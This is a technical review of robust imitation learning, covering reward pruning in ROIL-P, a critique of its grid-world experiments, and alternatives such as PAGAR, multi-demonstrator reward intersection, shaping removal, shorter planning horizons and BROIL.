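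Another possibility is to drop û and measure how much return is lost by taking the demonstrated actions. Under a given w, this loss is the best return of any policy minus b(w), the best return of a consistent policy. The real expert is consistent, so its return can't exceed b(w), and the loss is never larger than the expert's true shortfall. If the expert is within τ of optimal, a test on this loss can't delete the true reward, no matter how the dataset's states were selected. The test also needs no estimate of the expert's visits. In the two-place hospital, the loss takes the correct values of 0 and 9. In the two-exit problem, the test prunes nothing, because the only demonstrated action makes no difference to the return. The drawback is that the test ignores evidence in the state frequencies when the data are on-policy.

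### What keeping 10% of the samples means

As implemented, ROIL-P doesn't require the designer to choose the tolerance τ. It keeps 10% of the draws, and that fraction determines τ. This is convenient, since few designers could say how many units of return an expert might be losing. However, keeping 10% of the draws doesn't imply a 10% or 90% chance of deleting the true reward.

In the two-exit problem, half of all uniform draws are positive, and pruning keeps them even with τ = 0. Keeping only the top 10%, the weights above 0.8, would require τ = −0.8, which the definition doesn't allow. The shortfalls are negative because û corresponds to ten visits to the plus state, more than any policy can make. The learner always takes a1, whether it keeps half the draws or a tenth, so the rule leads to the riskiest row of the table.

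With more features, the same percentage can be far too lax. Suppose the expert makes one separate choice for each feature and always picks the option with more of it. The rewards that make this behaviour optimal are those with no negative weights. They fill half of the allowed set when there is one feature, 12.5% when there are three and about 0.1% when there are ten. Keeping 10% is therefore roughly right for three features, but for ten it keeps about a hundred times too many rewards.

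The rule also discards 10% of rewards whether the learner has seen one demonstration or ten thousand, though more data can change which ones. A learner that adjusted to the amount of evidence would prune lightly at first, when û is least reliable, and more heavily as û improved.

The resulting tolerance τ is still worth checking, because the rule keeps the best 10% of rewards even if the expert looks poor under all of them. In that case, τ will be large compared with the range of possible returns, which is a sign that the expert isn't near-optimal, the features are wrong or the data are off-policy.

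### Small weights and indifferent rewards

Multiplying a weight vector by a positive number multiplies its shortfall by the same number. If τ is above 0, any vector will therefore pass an absolute tolerance once it is scaled down far enough. In the two-exit problem with τ = 1.9, the weight −1 is pruned but −0.1 is kept. The tolerance limits the strength of a preference for the minus state without eliminating it, so the learner still hedges against the weaker version.

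How much this matters in practice depends on the number of features. With one feature, half of the uniform draws have absolute weights that sum to less than 0.5. That share falls to about 3% with five features and about 0.1% with ten. A sample in ten dimensions will contain hardly any scaled-down copies of the discarded rewards, so ROIL-P hedges less there than its formal definition implies.

Pruning can also go wrong when all policies earn nearly the same under some candidate rewards. Almost any expert looks near-optimal under such a reward, so the expert's shortfall is small. The 10% rule keeps the rewards with the smallest shortfalls, so these rewards can fill much of the quota and exclude the true reward if the expert is imperfect or û is noisy. No policy can have much regret under them, so the reported worst case may be low for a reason unrelated to the demonstrations.

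Huang and colleagues mention a relative tolerance, which requires the expert to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best return. The expert's share of the best return doesn't change when the reward is rescaled, but it does change when a constant is added, and it makes sense only for positive returns. If the expert earns 6 and the best policy earns 10, the share is 60%. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises these returns to 16 and 20, and the share to 80%. Dividing the shortfall by the gap between the best and worst policies' returns would avoid both problems, but it would require solving one more decision process per draw.

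No choice of tolerance can prune weights on a feature that was absent from the expert's environment. Huang and colleagues computed an expert policy on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, then put their learner on a 50 × 50 grid that also had a fifth type. The demonstrations left the weight on the new terrain unconstrained, and the learner's maximin policy avoided that terrain completely.

A second expert from another environment can fill such a gap. Huang and colleagues added two blocks with unknown effects to a pole-balancing task. The learner avoided both blocks when its guidance came from an expert who had worked only near the blue block and had kept away from it. The learner moved further towards the yellow block after they added an expert who had worked safely near that one.

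### Samples that miss the corners

Sampling lowers the reported worst case even without pruning. Regan and Boutilier explain that minimising regret against only some of the possible rewards gives a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because the adversary can choose only from those rewards.

The restriction is severe when there are many features. Basic ROIL's worst cases put all the weight on a single feature, but with ten features, only about 1% of uniform draws contain a weight of at least 0.5, and about one in a billion contains a weight of at least 0.9.

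Suppose an undemonstrated start state has 20 exits that each end the run, two for each of ten features. One exit in each pair raises its feature total by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Basic ROIL picks an exit at random, and its computed worst-case regret is 1. If it used 1,000 uniformly drawn vectors instead of the corners, the computed regret would typically be about 0.6 or less. This drop would come only from the choice of candidates, since the learner has no demonstrations. Its policy might also favour some exits merely because of which vectors were drawn.

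Doko and colleagues compare basic ROIL, which uses the corners, with ROIL-P, which uses the samples that survive pruning. ROIL-P therefore differs in both sampling and pruning, so a better result may not be entirely due to pruning. Running the linear program on a random tenth of the original samples would show how much sampling contributes.

The learner could also reduce how much the sample understates the worst case. It could test the 2k original corners alongside the random draws and keep those that pass, which would take only 20 extra tests with ten features. A more thorough approach would adapt Regan and Boutilier's repeated search for the reward that gives the highest regret, using the inequalities from Huang and colleagues' test to describe the pruned set. Each search would take a lot of computation, but in Regan and Boutilier's experiments the gap between the reported and actual worst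 case shrank very quickly in the early rounds, so a few searches might correct most of the error.

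## What the grid-world experiments show

Doko and colleagues compared ROIL and ROIL-P with three other methods on a simulated grid of 40 by 40 squares, which gives 1,600 states. Each square has a colour, and the colours are the features, so a reward consists of one weight per colour. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but a little noise sometimes takes it to a different neighbouring square. To create an expert, the researchers drew the true weights uniformly from the allowed set and computed the best policy for them, but they did not give the weights to the methods being compared.

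The on-policy demonstrations were runs by this expert. For the off-policy demonstrations, an agent moved at random, and the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each square the agent visited. The datasets contained up to 10,000 samples. Each point on the published curves is an average over ten random seeds, with bars showing the standard error.

The three comparison methods were LPAL, GAIL and naive behaviour cloning. GAIL ran without its entropy term, but leaving it out made little difference to the results. The cloning method copied the expert in every square that appeared in the data and moved at random everywhere else.

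### Two ways to score a policy

One set of plots shows each policy's return under the true reward. This is what a user would care about, but it can be measured only in simulation, because calculating it requires the true reward weights, which the learner doesn't know.

The other set shows what Doko and colleagues call robust regret, a worst-case measure for which they give no formula. The plots include a line for the expert, whose regret against itself would be 0, but the lowest value marked on the axis is 10. The benchmark is therefore probably the one in ROIL's objective, the best consistent expert under the worst allowed reward.

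A policy can do well on return under the true reward and badly on worst-case regret, or the reverse. In the two-exit problem, always taking the exit to the plus state gives the highest possible return but also the highest possible worst-case regret. Basic ROIL's coin toss halves that regret but gives a return of zero.

If the benchmark is indeed ROIL's own, basic ROIL has the lowest robust regret of any consistent policy by construction. A low curve for ROIL then confirms that the linear program works, but is no evidence that minimising robust regret is a good idea. ROIL-P can at best tie with ROIL on robust regret, because its policy is also consistent with the data and it ignores most of the rewards that count towards the score. Any improvement from pruning would therefore have to appear in the return.

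### What the comparison found

LPAL performed very well on-policy, but neither it nor the other occupancy-matching methods worked well off-policy, where the random walk distorted their estimate of the expert's visits. ROIL worked well in both settings but could be "quite conservative" on small datasets. Doko and colleagues report that pruning made it less conservative and significantly improved its performance.

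The paper presents these results as curves and in words, without a table of returns. It doesn't state how large the improvement from pruning was, at what dataset size it disappeared, or whether it occurred on-policy, off-policy or both. The discussion also omits cloning's results, although cloning is the natural comparison off-policy. Like ROIL, cloning ignores how often each state appears, and it doesn't need a model of the environment.

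It is also unclear how many rewards the curves cover. According to the experiment's description, each run drew new weights, but the caption of the return plots refers to a fixed reward. The plots fit the caption better. Positive and negative colour weights are equally likely, so over many draws a policy that moves at random would average a return of about 0. The return plots include such a policy, yet the lowest values marked on their axes are 50 on-policy and 40 off-policy.

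If the reward was fixed, the error bars reflect only variation in the demonstrations the learner received, and do not show how the ranking of the methods would change with different reward weights. The bars show standard errors, and with ten seeds a 95% confidence interval would be a little over twice as wide.

### How much of the grid the samples cover

ROIL is certain to recover the expert's policy once every state has a demonstration, so the off-policy results depend heavily on coverage. If the samples came from squares drawn independently and uniformly, the average coverage of the 1,600 squares would be:

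| Samples | Squares with a demonstration |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

A random walk covers the grid more slowly because it keeps returning to squares it has just left. But the larger off-policy datasets probably leave few gaps, so both ROIL and cloning should perform close to the expert on them. The comparison is informative mainly on the small datasets, where the learner must choose actions in hundreds of squares for which it has no example.

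Cloning is at a disadvantage in squares without demonstrations because it moves at random there. A slightly better version could copy the action from the nearest demonstrated square, since neighbouring squares in a grid often share the same best direction. Comparing ROIL with this version would be a simple way to test whether its model of the environment and linear program justify the extra work.

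The random walk is also a fairly favourable form of off-policy data. A teacher who concentrated on the hardest parts of the task might give hundreds of examples from a few squares and none from the rest. Basic ROIL would then hedge over most of the grid. Doko and colleagues don't include this case in their main experiments.

Most of a long on-policy recording repeats the same few squares, because an expert who likes red squares goes to a red area and stays there. If each run lasted 100 steps, 10,000 samples would contain only 100 starting squares and the routes from them. Basic ROIL gains little from the repetition, while LPAL uses it to work out which colours the expert prefers. ROIL-P can do the same, so pruning should give a clear gain here.

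### Pruning on the random walk

The case for pruning is much weaker with off-policy data because a square's features are just its colour, whichever of the four actions is taken. The expert's estimated colour totals therefore depend only on which squares appear in the dataset and when. In the off-policy data, those squares come from a random walk that does not depend on the reward.

The pruning test takes only these totals from the demonstrations. An expert who seeks red and an expert who seeks blue would give different actions along the same random walk, but their estimated totals would be identical, so ROIL-P would keep the same rewards for both. The off-policy test therefore uses no information about what the expert wants.

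A simplified grid shows which rewards the test would favour. Suppose there are five colours, equally common and well mixed, so that the random walk spends a fifth of its time on each. Suppose also that the best policy reaches its favourite colour almost at once and can stay there. The estimated shortfall per step is then the largest weight minus the average weight:

| Candidate reward | Largest weight | Average weight | Estimated shortfall per step |
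|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every colour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −1 on red, 0 on the others | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 on red, −0.5 on blue, 0 on the others | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 on red, 0 on the others | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The test tends to keep rewards under which moving at random is nearly as good as any other behaviour. A reward of 1 for red alone has the largest shortfall the weights allow, so it would be among the first to be pruned, even if the true expert cared only about red.

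ROIL-P can still do well off-policy after deleting the true reward. It takes the expert's action in every demonstrated square, so the deletion affects only its choices elsewhere, which matter less as coverage grows. Doko and colleagues report that it performed well in both settings. But any advantage over basic ROIL in the off-policy runs must have a cause other than ruling out rewards that conflict with the expert's behaviour. If the plots used a single true reward, one possible cause is luck, because the surviving rewards could happen to suit that reward even though they were chosen without reference to it.

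The alternative test from the discussion of pruning, which measures how much return a learner would lose by taking the demonstrated actions, would suit this experiment better. Under a reward that favours blue, a learner following a red-seeking expert's directions would lose return wherever those directions led away from blue. The test would detect this loss from the actions, regardless of what determined the squares in the demonstrations.

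### Sampling and pruning together

Basic ROIL checks the corners of the reward set, while ROIL-P checks random draws that survive pruning. Random draws had an advantage even before pruning, because the experiment drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution. With five colours, only about one draw in 20,000 would land close to a corner, that is, put a weight of at least 0.9, positive or negative, on a single colour. Basic ROIL was therefore guarding against rewards that the experiment would almost never produce, and replacing the corners with random draws might have raised the return even without pruning.

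The main comparison doesn't include a version of ROIL that samples without pruning, so the improvement that Doko and colleagues credit to pruning is the combined effect of sampling and pruning. The curves can't establish how much of it comes from pruning alone. With on-policy data, pruning probably contributes a large share, because the expert's visits then carry information about the weights.

The expert was also ideal for the pruning rule. It was exactly optimal for a reward that the colours could fully express, so with on-policy data, only sampling error could make the true reward look bad. A real porter has habits, makes mistakes, and may care about things the designer never listed as features. Each of these increases the true reward's apparent shortfall, which makes it more likely to be pruned. The grid-world results don't show how bad an expert would have to be before ROIL-P did worse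 than ROIL.

In the main results, ROIL-P also always kept 10% of the draws, with no comparison to 1%, 30% or a fixed tolerance τ. A designer therefore can't tell whether 10% is a safe default or just worked on this grid. Testing several percentages with experts of varying skill would be the most useful addition, since the main question about the method is the trade-off between caution and the risk of pruning the true reward.

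The main text also omits the number of colours, the discount factor, the noise strength and the number of weight vectors drawn, and refers readers to an appendix for details. The number of colours matters especially because it determines how strict a 10% share is.

### Beyond one grid

All the published curves come from a small problem with finitely many states and known dynamics. Doko and colleagues left out running times because they were interested in how much data each method needs. That is reasonable for a first test, but ROIL-P solves an ordinary decision process for every weight vector it draws, and the time this takes would matter on larger problems.

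They also describe a driving simulator. The car starts in the bottom row of a grid and advances one row at each step, staying in its column or moving one column sideways. It returns to the bottom from the top row, so the road never ends. The car must avoid other motorists, and the outermost columns count as off-road and carry a negative reward. Neither the main text nor the conference poster by Doko and colleagues reports results from the simulator.

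The simulator would be a useful second test because it is obvious there whether more of a feature is better or worse. A designer could tell the learner in advance that collisions are bad, as Syed and Schapire's method requires, and see whether pruning still helped.

No independent replication or extension of ROIL appears to have been published by December 2026. Doko and Brown, two of ROIL's four developers, list the original article but no follow-up among their publications. Seo and colleagues address a related problem, the mismatch in states, by making behaviour cloning more robust. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) also solves a minimax problem over occupancy frequencies, but its adversary picks the transition probabilities from a set around a nominal model. It therefore guards against errors in the transition probabilities, which ROIL assumes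 are known, and leaves open how far one can safely prune the rewards.

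## Other ways to narrow what the worst case may choose from

ROIL-P discards rewards by assuming that the expert is nearly optimal. A designer who doubts this can instead discard imagined experts or combine evidence from several imperfect demonstrators. Removing duplicate rewards or planning over a shorter horizon can also shrink the problem, without any need to judge the expert.

### Keeping only experts who match the feature totals

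For demonstrations that are close to on-policy, Doko and colleagues propose a second extension of ROIL. It keeps all the rewards but discards consistent experts whose feature totals are far from the estimated ones. An expert with occupancy frequency v remains only if

‖Φᵀ(û − v)‖∞ ≤ ε

so no feature total may differ from its estimate by more than ε. If the recordings show a porter crossing about 20 metres of carpet per run, the adversary can no longer imagine one who crosses 200.

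The problem is still a linear program. The new condition amounts to 2k linear inequalities, and the reward set keeps its 2k corners, so the learner doesn't need to sample. Each b(w) takes a little more work to compute, because a limit on feature totals makes the choices in different states depend on each other, so the learner can no longer solve for b(w) as an ordinary decision process.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that the learner's regret against the expert is at most e + ε under every allowed reward, where e is again the largest error in the estimated feature totals. The proof is short:

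w·Φᵀ(uₑ − u) ≤ ‖Φᵀ(uₑ − u)‖∞
≤ ‖Φᵀ(uₑ − û)‖∞ + ‖Φᵀ(û − u)‖∞
≤ e + ε

The expression on the left is the regret. The first inequality holds because the absolute weights sum to at most 1, and the second because the distance through û is at least the direct distance. The last inequality requires the learner's own totals to be within ε of the estimate. Doko and colleagues' description of the program changes only the imagined experts, so an implementation should add the same constraint for the learner. Without it, the learner is only guaranteed to be within 2ε of the remaining experts, and the bound grows to e + 3ε.

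The proof does not depend on minimising worst-case regret, so every policy in the set has the same guarantee. Shrinking ε improves this guarantee until the set is empty. With the smallest ε that leaves a policy in the set, the method is LPAL plus a requirement that the learner take the demonstrated actions. Minimising regret within the set becomes useful when ε is at least e. The set then contains the real expert's policy, so the worst-case value that the program computes is a valid bound, and it is never looser than e + ε.

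In the two-exit problem with on-policy data, where e is 1, setting ε = 2 leaves only experts who take a1 at least 94% of the time. ROIL then takes a1 about 97% of the time and loses 0.5 against the expert, whereas the coin toss loses 9.

On real data e is unknown. Doko and colleagues suggest setting ε to a multiple, 1 or more, of the smallest mismatch with û that any valid policy can achieve. But the policy that achieves it may contradict the demonstrations. In the two-state example where LPAL learned to leave state 1, the smallest mismatch is 0.4, while the only consistent policy has a mismatch of 4, so the set is empty unless the multiple is at least 10. The multiple must again be at least 10 with ten complete on-policy runs of which seven start in state 1, where the two mismatches are 0.2 and 2. Theorem 1 assumes that the set isn't empty. Using the smallest mismatch among consistent policies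 would avoid the problem.

This restriction works better than reward pruning when the state frequencies are reliable but the expert may be mediocre. If the expert falls short of optimal by ξ, pruning with a safe tolerance limits the loss against the expert to ξ + 2e, whereas restricting the experts with ε = e limits it to 2e. Setting the threshold too low is also less harmful. Theorem 1 still holds if ε excludes the real expert, provided some policy remains, whereas too small a tolerance τ can remove the true reward, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

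The drawback is that the learner stays close to the expert. The inequalities hold in both directions, so the learner can't outperform a poor expert by more than e + ε. If a teacher chose the states, e can be very large (19 in the two-exit problem). A small ε then only holds the learner to the wrong totals. Doko and colleagues' main experiments don't include this version of ROIL.

### PAGAR and the danger of keeping too few rewards

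The main risk of strict pruning discussed so far is sampling error. Another is that the reward that best fits the demonstrations may not describe the task, even with plenty of data. Zhou and Li (2023) designed *PAGAR* (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward) to address this concern. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) extended the theory and the experiments.

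PAGAR scores each reward by the demonstrations' return under it minus the best return of any policy. It keeps the rewards that score at least δ and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over them. The score is the negative of ROIL-P's shortfall, so in this basic form the pruning rule matches ROIL-P's with τ = −δ. Unlike ROIL-P, PAGAR measures regret against the best policy overall and doesn't require the learner to repeat the demonstrated actions.

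PAGAR's rewards are neural networks, so there are no corners to check. It trains three networks in turn. The antagonist learns to maximise return under the current reward and stands in for the best policy. The protagonist, the policy the user keeps, trains on the same reward and learns partly from the antagonist's runs. The reward network then learns to widen the gap between the two policies, with a penalty if its score falls below δ. This only approximates the minimax problem, whereas ROIL's linear program solves its own version exactly.

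Zhou and Li warn against making the set too large or too small. If it is too large, it may contain a reward and its opposite, and no policy can do well under both. Basic ROIL's reward set contains such a pair. If δ is as high as possible, only the best-scoring reward remains, and PAGAR reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on one reward that may be wrong. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting its size according to how well the learned policy does.

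Their example of the second danger is a small decision process in which a successful policy must visit each of two states with probability at least one half within five steps. This requires taking action a2 at the start with probability between 0.5 and about 0.7. The candidate rewards mix a reward for visiting one state with a reward for visiting the other. A reward for the first state alone has the highest score, about 2.8. The best policy for that reward always takes a2, so it reaches the second state less than a quarter of the time and fails. The minimax-regret policy succeeds with any δ below 1.1.

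Hedging works well in this example because the task requires a mixture of the two actions. The candidates also include no opposite rewards, since each gives non-negative weight to both states. A very loose threshold therefore does no harm here, and pruning is unnecessary. The two-exit problem requires a firm choice, and a loose threshold fails there. A designer should worry about a small candidate set or a large one depending on which of these problems the real task resembles.

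The theory behind PAGAR assumes that, under any reward that describes the task properly, every policy within c of the best return is acceptable. If some policy, perhaps the expert's, has a regret below c under every reward in the set, then the minimax-regret policy does too. The minimax-regret policy is therefore acceptable if at least one reward in the set describes the task. A designer can't check these conditions without knowing the task, but they explain why demonstrations help. Demonstrations remove rewards under which no policy resembling the expert's could have low regret.

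Zhou and Li tested PAGAR on two maze tasks in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. In one, it must fetch a key and unlock a door, and in the other, it must get through an opening in a wall. They compared PAGAR with GAIL and with VAIL, a variant of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminating network can use. The learner received ten demonstrations, with average returns of 0.92 and 0.93, and then only one. PAGAR reached high returns with fewer steps of experience, and with one demonstration its advantage over VAIL was substantial. In a transfer test, the learner had ten demonstrations from the wall task and had to solve mazes with more walls or with four rooms. PAGAR again did better than the alternatives. Zhou and Li published learning curves for these tests but no table of final returns.

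The 2024 paper does give figures for four simulated robots, where the learner couldn't explore and had only expert recordings and recordings of random behaviour. Here the researchers added PAGAR to an existing method called RECOIL and averaged over four seeds:

| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
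| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

These gains are weak evidence about the effect of the reward set's size. In this version PAGAR's objective is a small fixed term in the reward network's loss, without a threshold δ. In nearly all the robot tasks with GAIL and VAIL where the learner could explore, δ was at its maximum, which leaves only the best-scoring reward. In theory PAGAR should then match ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so any difference probably comes from the training procedure. For example, Zhou and Li report that PAGAR needed half as many iterations as GAIL and VAIL on HalfCheetah. But PAGAR trains two policies, and if each collects its own runs, half the iterations could use just as much experience.

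The maze tasks are the best evidence for hedging over a set of reward candidates, because PAGAR used a looser threshold there. Each method used only one setting in the mazes, so the results don't show how performance changes as the set grows.

### Intersecting the evidence of several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues narrow the reward set by combining the declared limits on several demonstrators' shortfalls. Writing εₖ for demonstrator k's limit and dₖ for that person's occupancy frequency, scaled to sum to 1, they keep a reward r if some list of state values v satisfies

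(1 − γ) Σₛ p₀(s) v(s) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k
v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state-action pair

The second line forces v(s) to be at least the best return available from state s. The first term of the first line is therefore at least the best possible return, and the whole line requires demonstrator k's return to be within εₖ of that best return.

This formulation would also help ROIL-P. The pruned set has too many faces to list, but with the extra variables v, 1,600 values and 6,400 inequalities describe it completely on the 40 × 40 grid. Testing a reward or optimising a linear function over the set then takes one linear program, but finding the reward with the largest regret remains hard.

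A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if ε′ < α/|Z|, where ε′ is the newcomer's declared limit, Z is the set of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the newcomer spends on pairs outside Z. No earlier limit can exclude the reward that gives 1/|Z| to each pair in Z and 0 to all others, because every earlier demonstrator is optimal under it. The newcomer falls short of optimal under this reward by exactly α/|Z|, so a declared limit below that amount excludes it.

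Shrinking isn't enough if the wrong rewards remain. Kim and colleagues therefore bound the gap, which is the largest amount by which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under any surviving reward. If d* is that policy's occupancy frequency, the gap is at most

min of ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

over all weighted averages (d, ε) of the demonstrators' frequencies and limits. The reason is that under a surviving reward the averaged behaviour d falls short by at most ε, and moving from d to d* changes the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, since no reward exceeds 1.

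If this gap is G, the truly optimal policy has a regret of at most G under every surviving reward, so the minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret is also at most G. If the true reward survives, the learner therefore loses at most G against the best policy. Kim and colleagues instead choose a single reward from the set, the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a deliberately weak policy.

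Demonstrators with complementary skills can still leave a completely wrong reward in the candidate set. Suppose a hospital has an east wing and a west wing, a run starts in either with equal probability, and the porter makes a single choice between a right and a wrong route. One porter always goes right in the east and wrong in the west, and the other always goes wrong in the east and right in the west. Both porters fall short of the optimum by 1/4, whether the reward is 1/2 for each right route or 1/2 for each wrong route. Even perfectly accurate limits on how far each porter falls short therefore can't rule out the reward for wrong routes. The bound above doesn't help either, because every average of the two porters is at a distance of 1 from the optimal behaviour.

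Their guarantee for groups of mediocre demonstrators doesn't apply here, because the misleading reward doesn't violate any demonstrator's limit. For it to apply, the porters would need to have something in common, such as heading for the right destination by inefficient routes.

The demonstrators in the grid-world experiment did have that in common. All of them headed for the same final square on a 20 × 20 grid, but the grid also had 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew only some of them. In one case, demonstrator k knew k portals. In the other, each knew just one. The learner had 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator and a declared limit of 0.1 for everyone. The comparison method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt), which looks for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour probable. The figures below are the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned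 reward, averaged over 20 maps:

| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive, because no demonstrator was good at using portals in general. MaxEnt barely improved, because it rewards common behaviour and most demonstrators ignored any given portal. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, because it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues' rule for choosing a reward guards against this, but measuring the resulting policy's return directly would have been more convincing.

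They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. They tested whether the trained model rated the correct answer higher than one with at most one error. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. MaxEnt averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score. This shows that the approach can work without a table of states, although they didn't train a policy with the learned judgements.

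All these guarantees assume that the declared limits never exclude the true reward. ROIL-P's tolerance carries a similar risk of excluding it, but here the risk grows with the number of demonstrators. If each of 20 limits has an independent 95% chance of being high enough, all 20 are high enough only 36% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting with generous values and lowering them gradually. This is a substantial concession for a worst-case method, because its guarantee depends on the limits being high enough.

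### Removing duplicate rewards

Some reward candidates differ only by potential shaping, which shifts every policy's return by the same amount. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) keep only one candidate from each such group. They use the maximin rule and prove that this reduction leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged.

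In their two-state example, the agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same place, and each action's reward can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The candidate rewards fill a square, but only the difference between the two rewards affects which action is better, so the square can be reduced to a line of differences from −1 to 1.

Collapsing the duplicates does not change the minimax regret policy, which is to toss a coin and has a worst-case regret of 0.5. The duplicates made the set look much bigger without making the policy more cautious. The policy is cautious because the rewards at the two ends of the line are opposites, and only evidence about the agent's aims could remove one of them.

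Maximin, unlike regret, needs a convention for normalising rewards. If nothing happens after the choice, every policy has a worst-case return of 0 on the square. Setting the second action's reward to 0 throughout makes maximin choose the second action, while centring the two rewards on 0 makes it choose each action with equal probability. Liu and colleagues avoid such changes by allowing only shaping that leaves every return unchanged.

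Removing duplicate rewards can still help an approximate solver. In a small maze, Liu and colleagues found that a persistent share of the adversary's updates went into shaping, which can't hurt the agent. Removing those directions substantially raised the worst-case return. They also trained a simulated walker with perturbed rewards and tested it under the original reward. Its return was −188 with the shaping component removed, −207 with half of it restored and −260 with all of it restored. The exact optimum is the same in all three cases, so the differences reflect how well the search worked. Basic ROIL solves its linear program exactly, so removing duplicates wouldn't improve its result.

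ROIL-P could benefit, because its pruning test can treat duplicates differently. Two rewards that differ by shaping have the same shortfall only if û satisfies the flow constraints. In the two-exit problem, û violates them because it puts all ten visits in the plus state and none at the start. The reward with w = −1 has a shortfall of 19. Adding 1.9 per step in the plus state and subtracting 17.1 for taking a1 doesn't change the return of any real policy, so the exit to the minus state is still the best choice. But it raises the expert's estimated return from −10 to 9, which reduces the shortfall to 0. The single feature in that problem can't express the altered reward, but a richer set of features could, and ROIL-P would then keep the altered reward even with τ = 0. Replacing û with a valid occupancy frequency close to it, such as LPAL's solution, would give all duplicates the same shortfall.

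### Planning over a shorter horizon

A learner can also reduce the influence of distant rewards. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward and compute the policy with a discount factor γ below the true one, γ₀. Their argument is that a short horizon limits which policies a reward can make optimal, so a learner with few examples is less likely to overfit. With probability at least 1 − p, they bound the loss in return by

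2R/(1 − γ)² · √( ln(|S||Π|/p) / 2N ) + R/(1 − γ₀) − R/(1 − γ)

where R is the largest reward, N the number of examples, |S| the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that some reward makes optimal at the discount factor γ. The first term is the cost of estimating the reward from few examples, and it grows with γ. The rest is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it vanishes when γ reaches γ₀.

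The bound supports a trade-off in choosing γ but is too loose to show which value is best. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R. At γ = 0.9, the bound's term for ignoring the future is already 90R. On a grid of 100 states, the bound falls below 100R only with more than about 1,500 examples, even if Π contains a single policy.

A shorter horizon can limit how many policies are optimal for some candidate reward only if something else, such as a small set of features, already limits the rewards. If every state-action pair can have its own reward, any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward even at γ = 0. Xu and colleagues state that the number of policies grows with γ, from one at γ = 0 to nearly all of them as γ approaches 1, but there can be a single policy at γ = 0 only if, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every candidate.

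The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid task with γ₀ = 0.99 and counted the states in which the learned policy disagreed with the expert. They tested a linear-programming method and MaxEnt, and for both, the best γ was below 0.99 in every task and at every dataset size. The best γ was high when examples were scarcest, fell sharply as they became more numerous and then rose again. They attribute the high initial value to the learner's greater need, when it has very few examples, for a long horizon to work out what to do in states it hasn't seen.

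Neither of the methods tested minimises worst-case regret, and a shorter horizon wouldn't make ROIL less conservative in the two-exit problem. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the discounted number of visits to the state a run enters from nine to one. The reported worst-case regret falls from 9 to 1, but the policy still chooses each exit with probability 1/2, and its loss under the true discount factor is still 9.

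Their way of choosing γ may be more useful to ROIL than the shorter horizon. They held out 20% of the expert's examples, trained on the rest with 20 values of γ, and picked the value whose policy best predicted the expert's actions in the held-out examples. This worked nearly as well as choosing γ with the expert's action known in every state. A designer could choose ROIL-P's tolerance τ or the limit ε on feature totals in the same way, without knowing the true reward. The designer would need to hold out whole states, because ROIL copies the demonstrated action in any state that remains in its data and would predict it correctly under every setting.

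## Replacing the worst case with a tail average, a mean or another benchmark

ROIL-P shortens the list of candidate rewards and then judges a policy by its regret under the worst one left. A learner can instead keep every candidate and change how it scores the policy across them. It can average over the worst few per cent of candidates or over all of them, or it can keep the worst case but measure return instead of regret. Both kinds of average require a weight or probability for each candidate, which ROIL does not need.

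### An average over the worst tail

Two of ROIL's developers had already tried replacing the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argued that worst-case methods produce overly cautious policies and that methods based on the average reward ignore risk. Their method, BROIL, lies between the two.

BROIL starts from a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each reward given the demonstrations. The usual model assumes that the expert makes occasional mistakes and takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the best return available after taking a in s, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Rewards that make the demonstrated actions look good become more probable. The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so a program draws N rewards from it and usually assigns each a probability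 of 1/N.

A policy then has N returns, one per sampled reward, and BROIL maximises

λ × (the mean return) + (1 − λ) × (the mean return over the worst 1 − α of the probability)

The second mean is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. The parameter α sets the size of the tail, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. The parameter λ sets how much the overall mean counts. With λ = 1, BROIL maximises only the overall mean. With λ = 0 and a tail of a single sample, it maximises the worst-case return over the samples.

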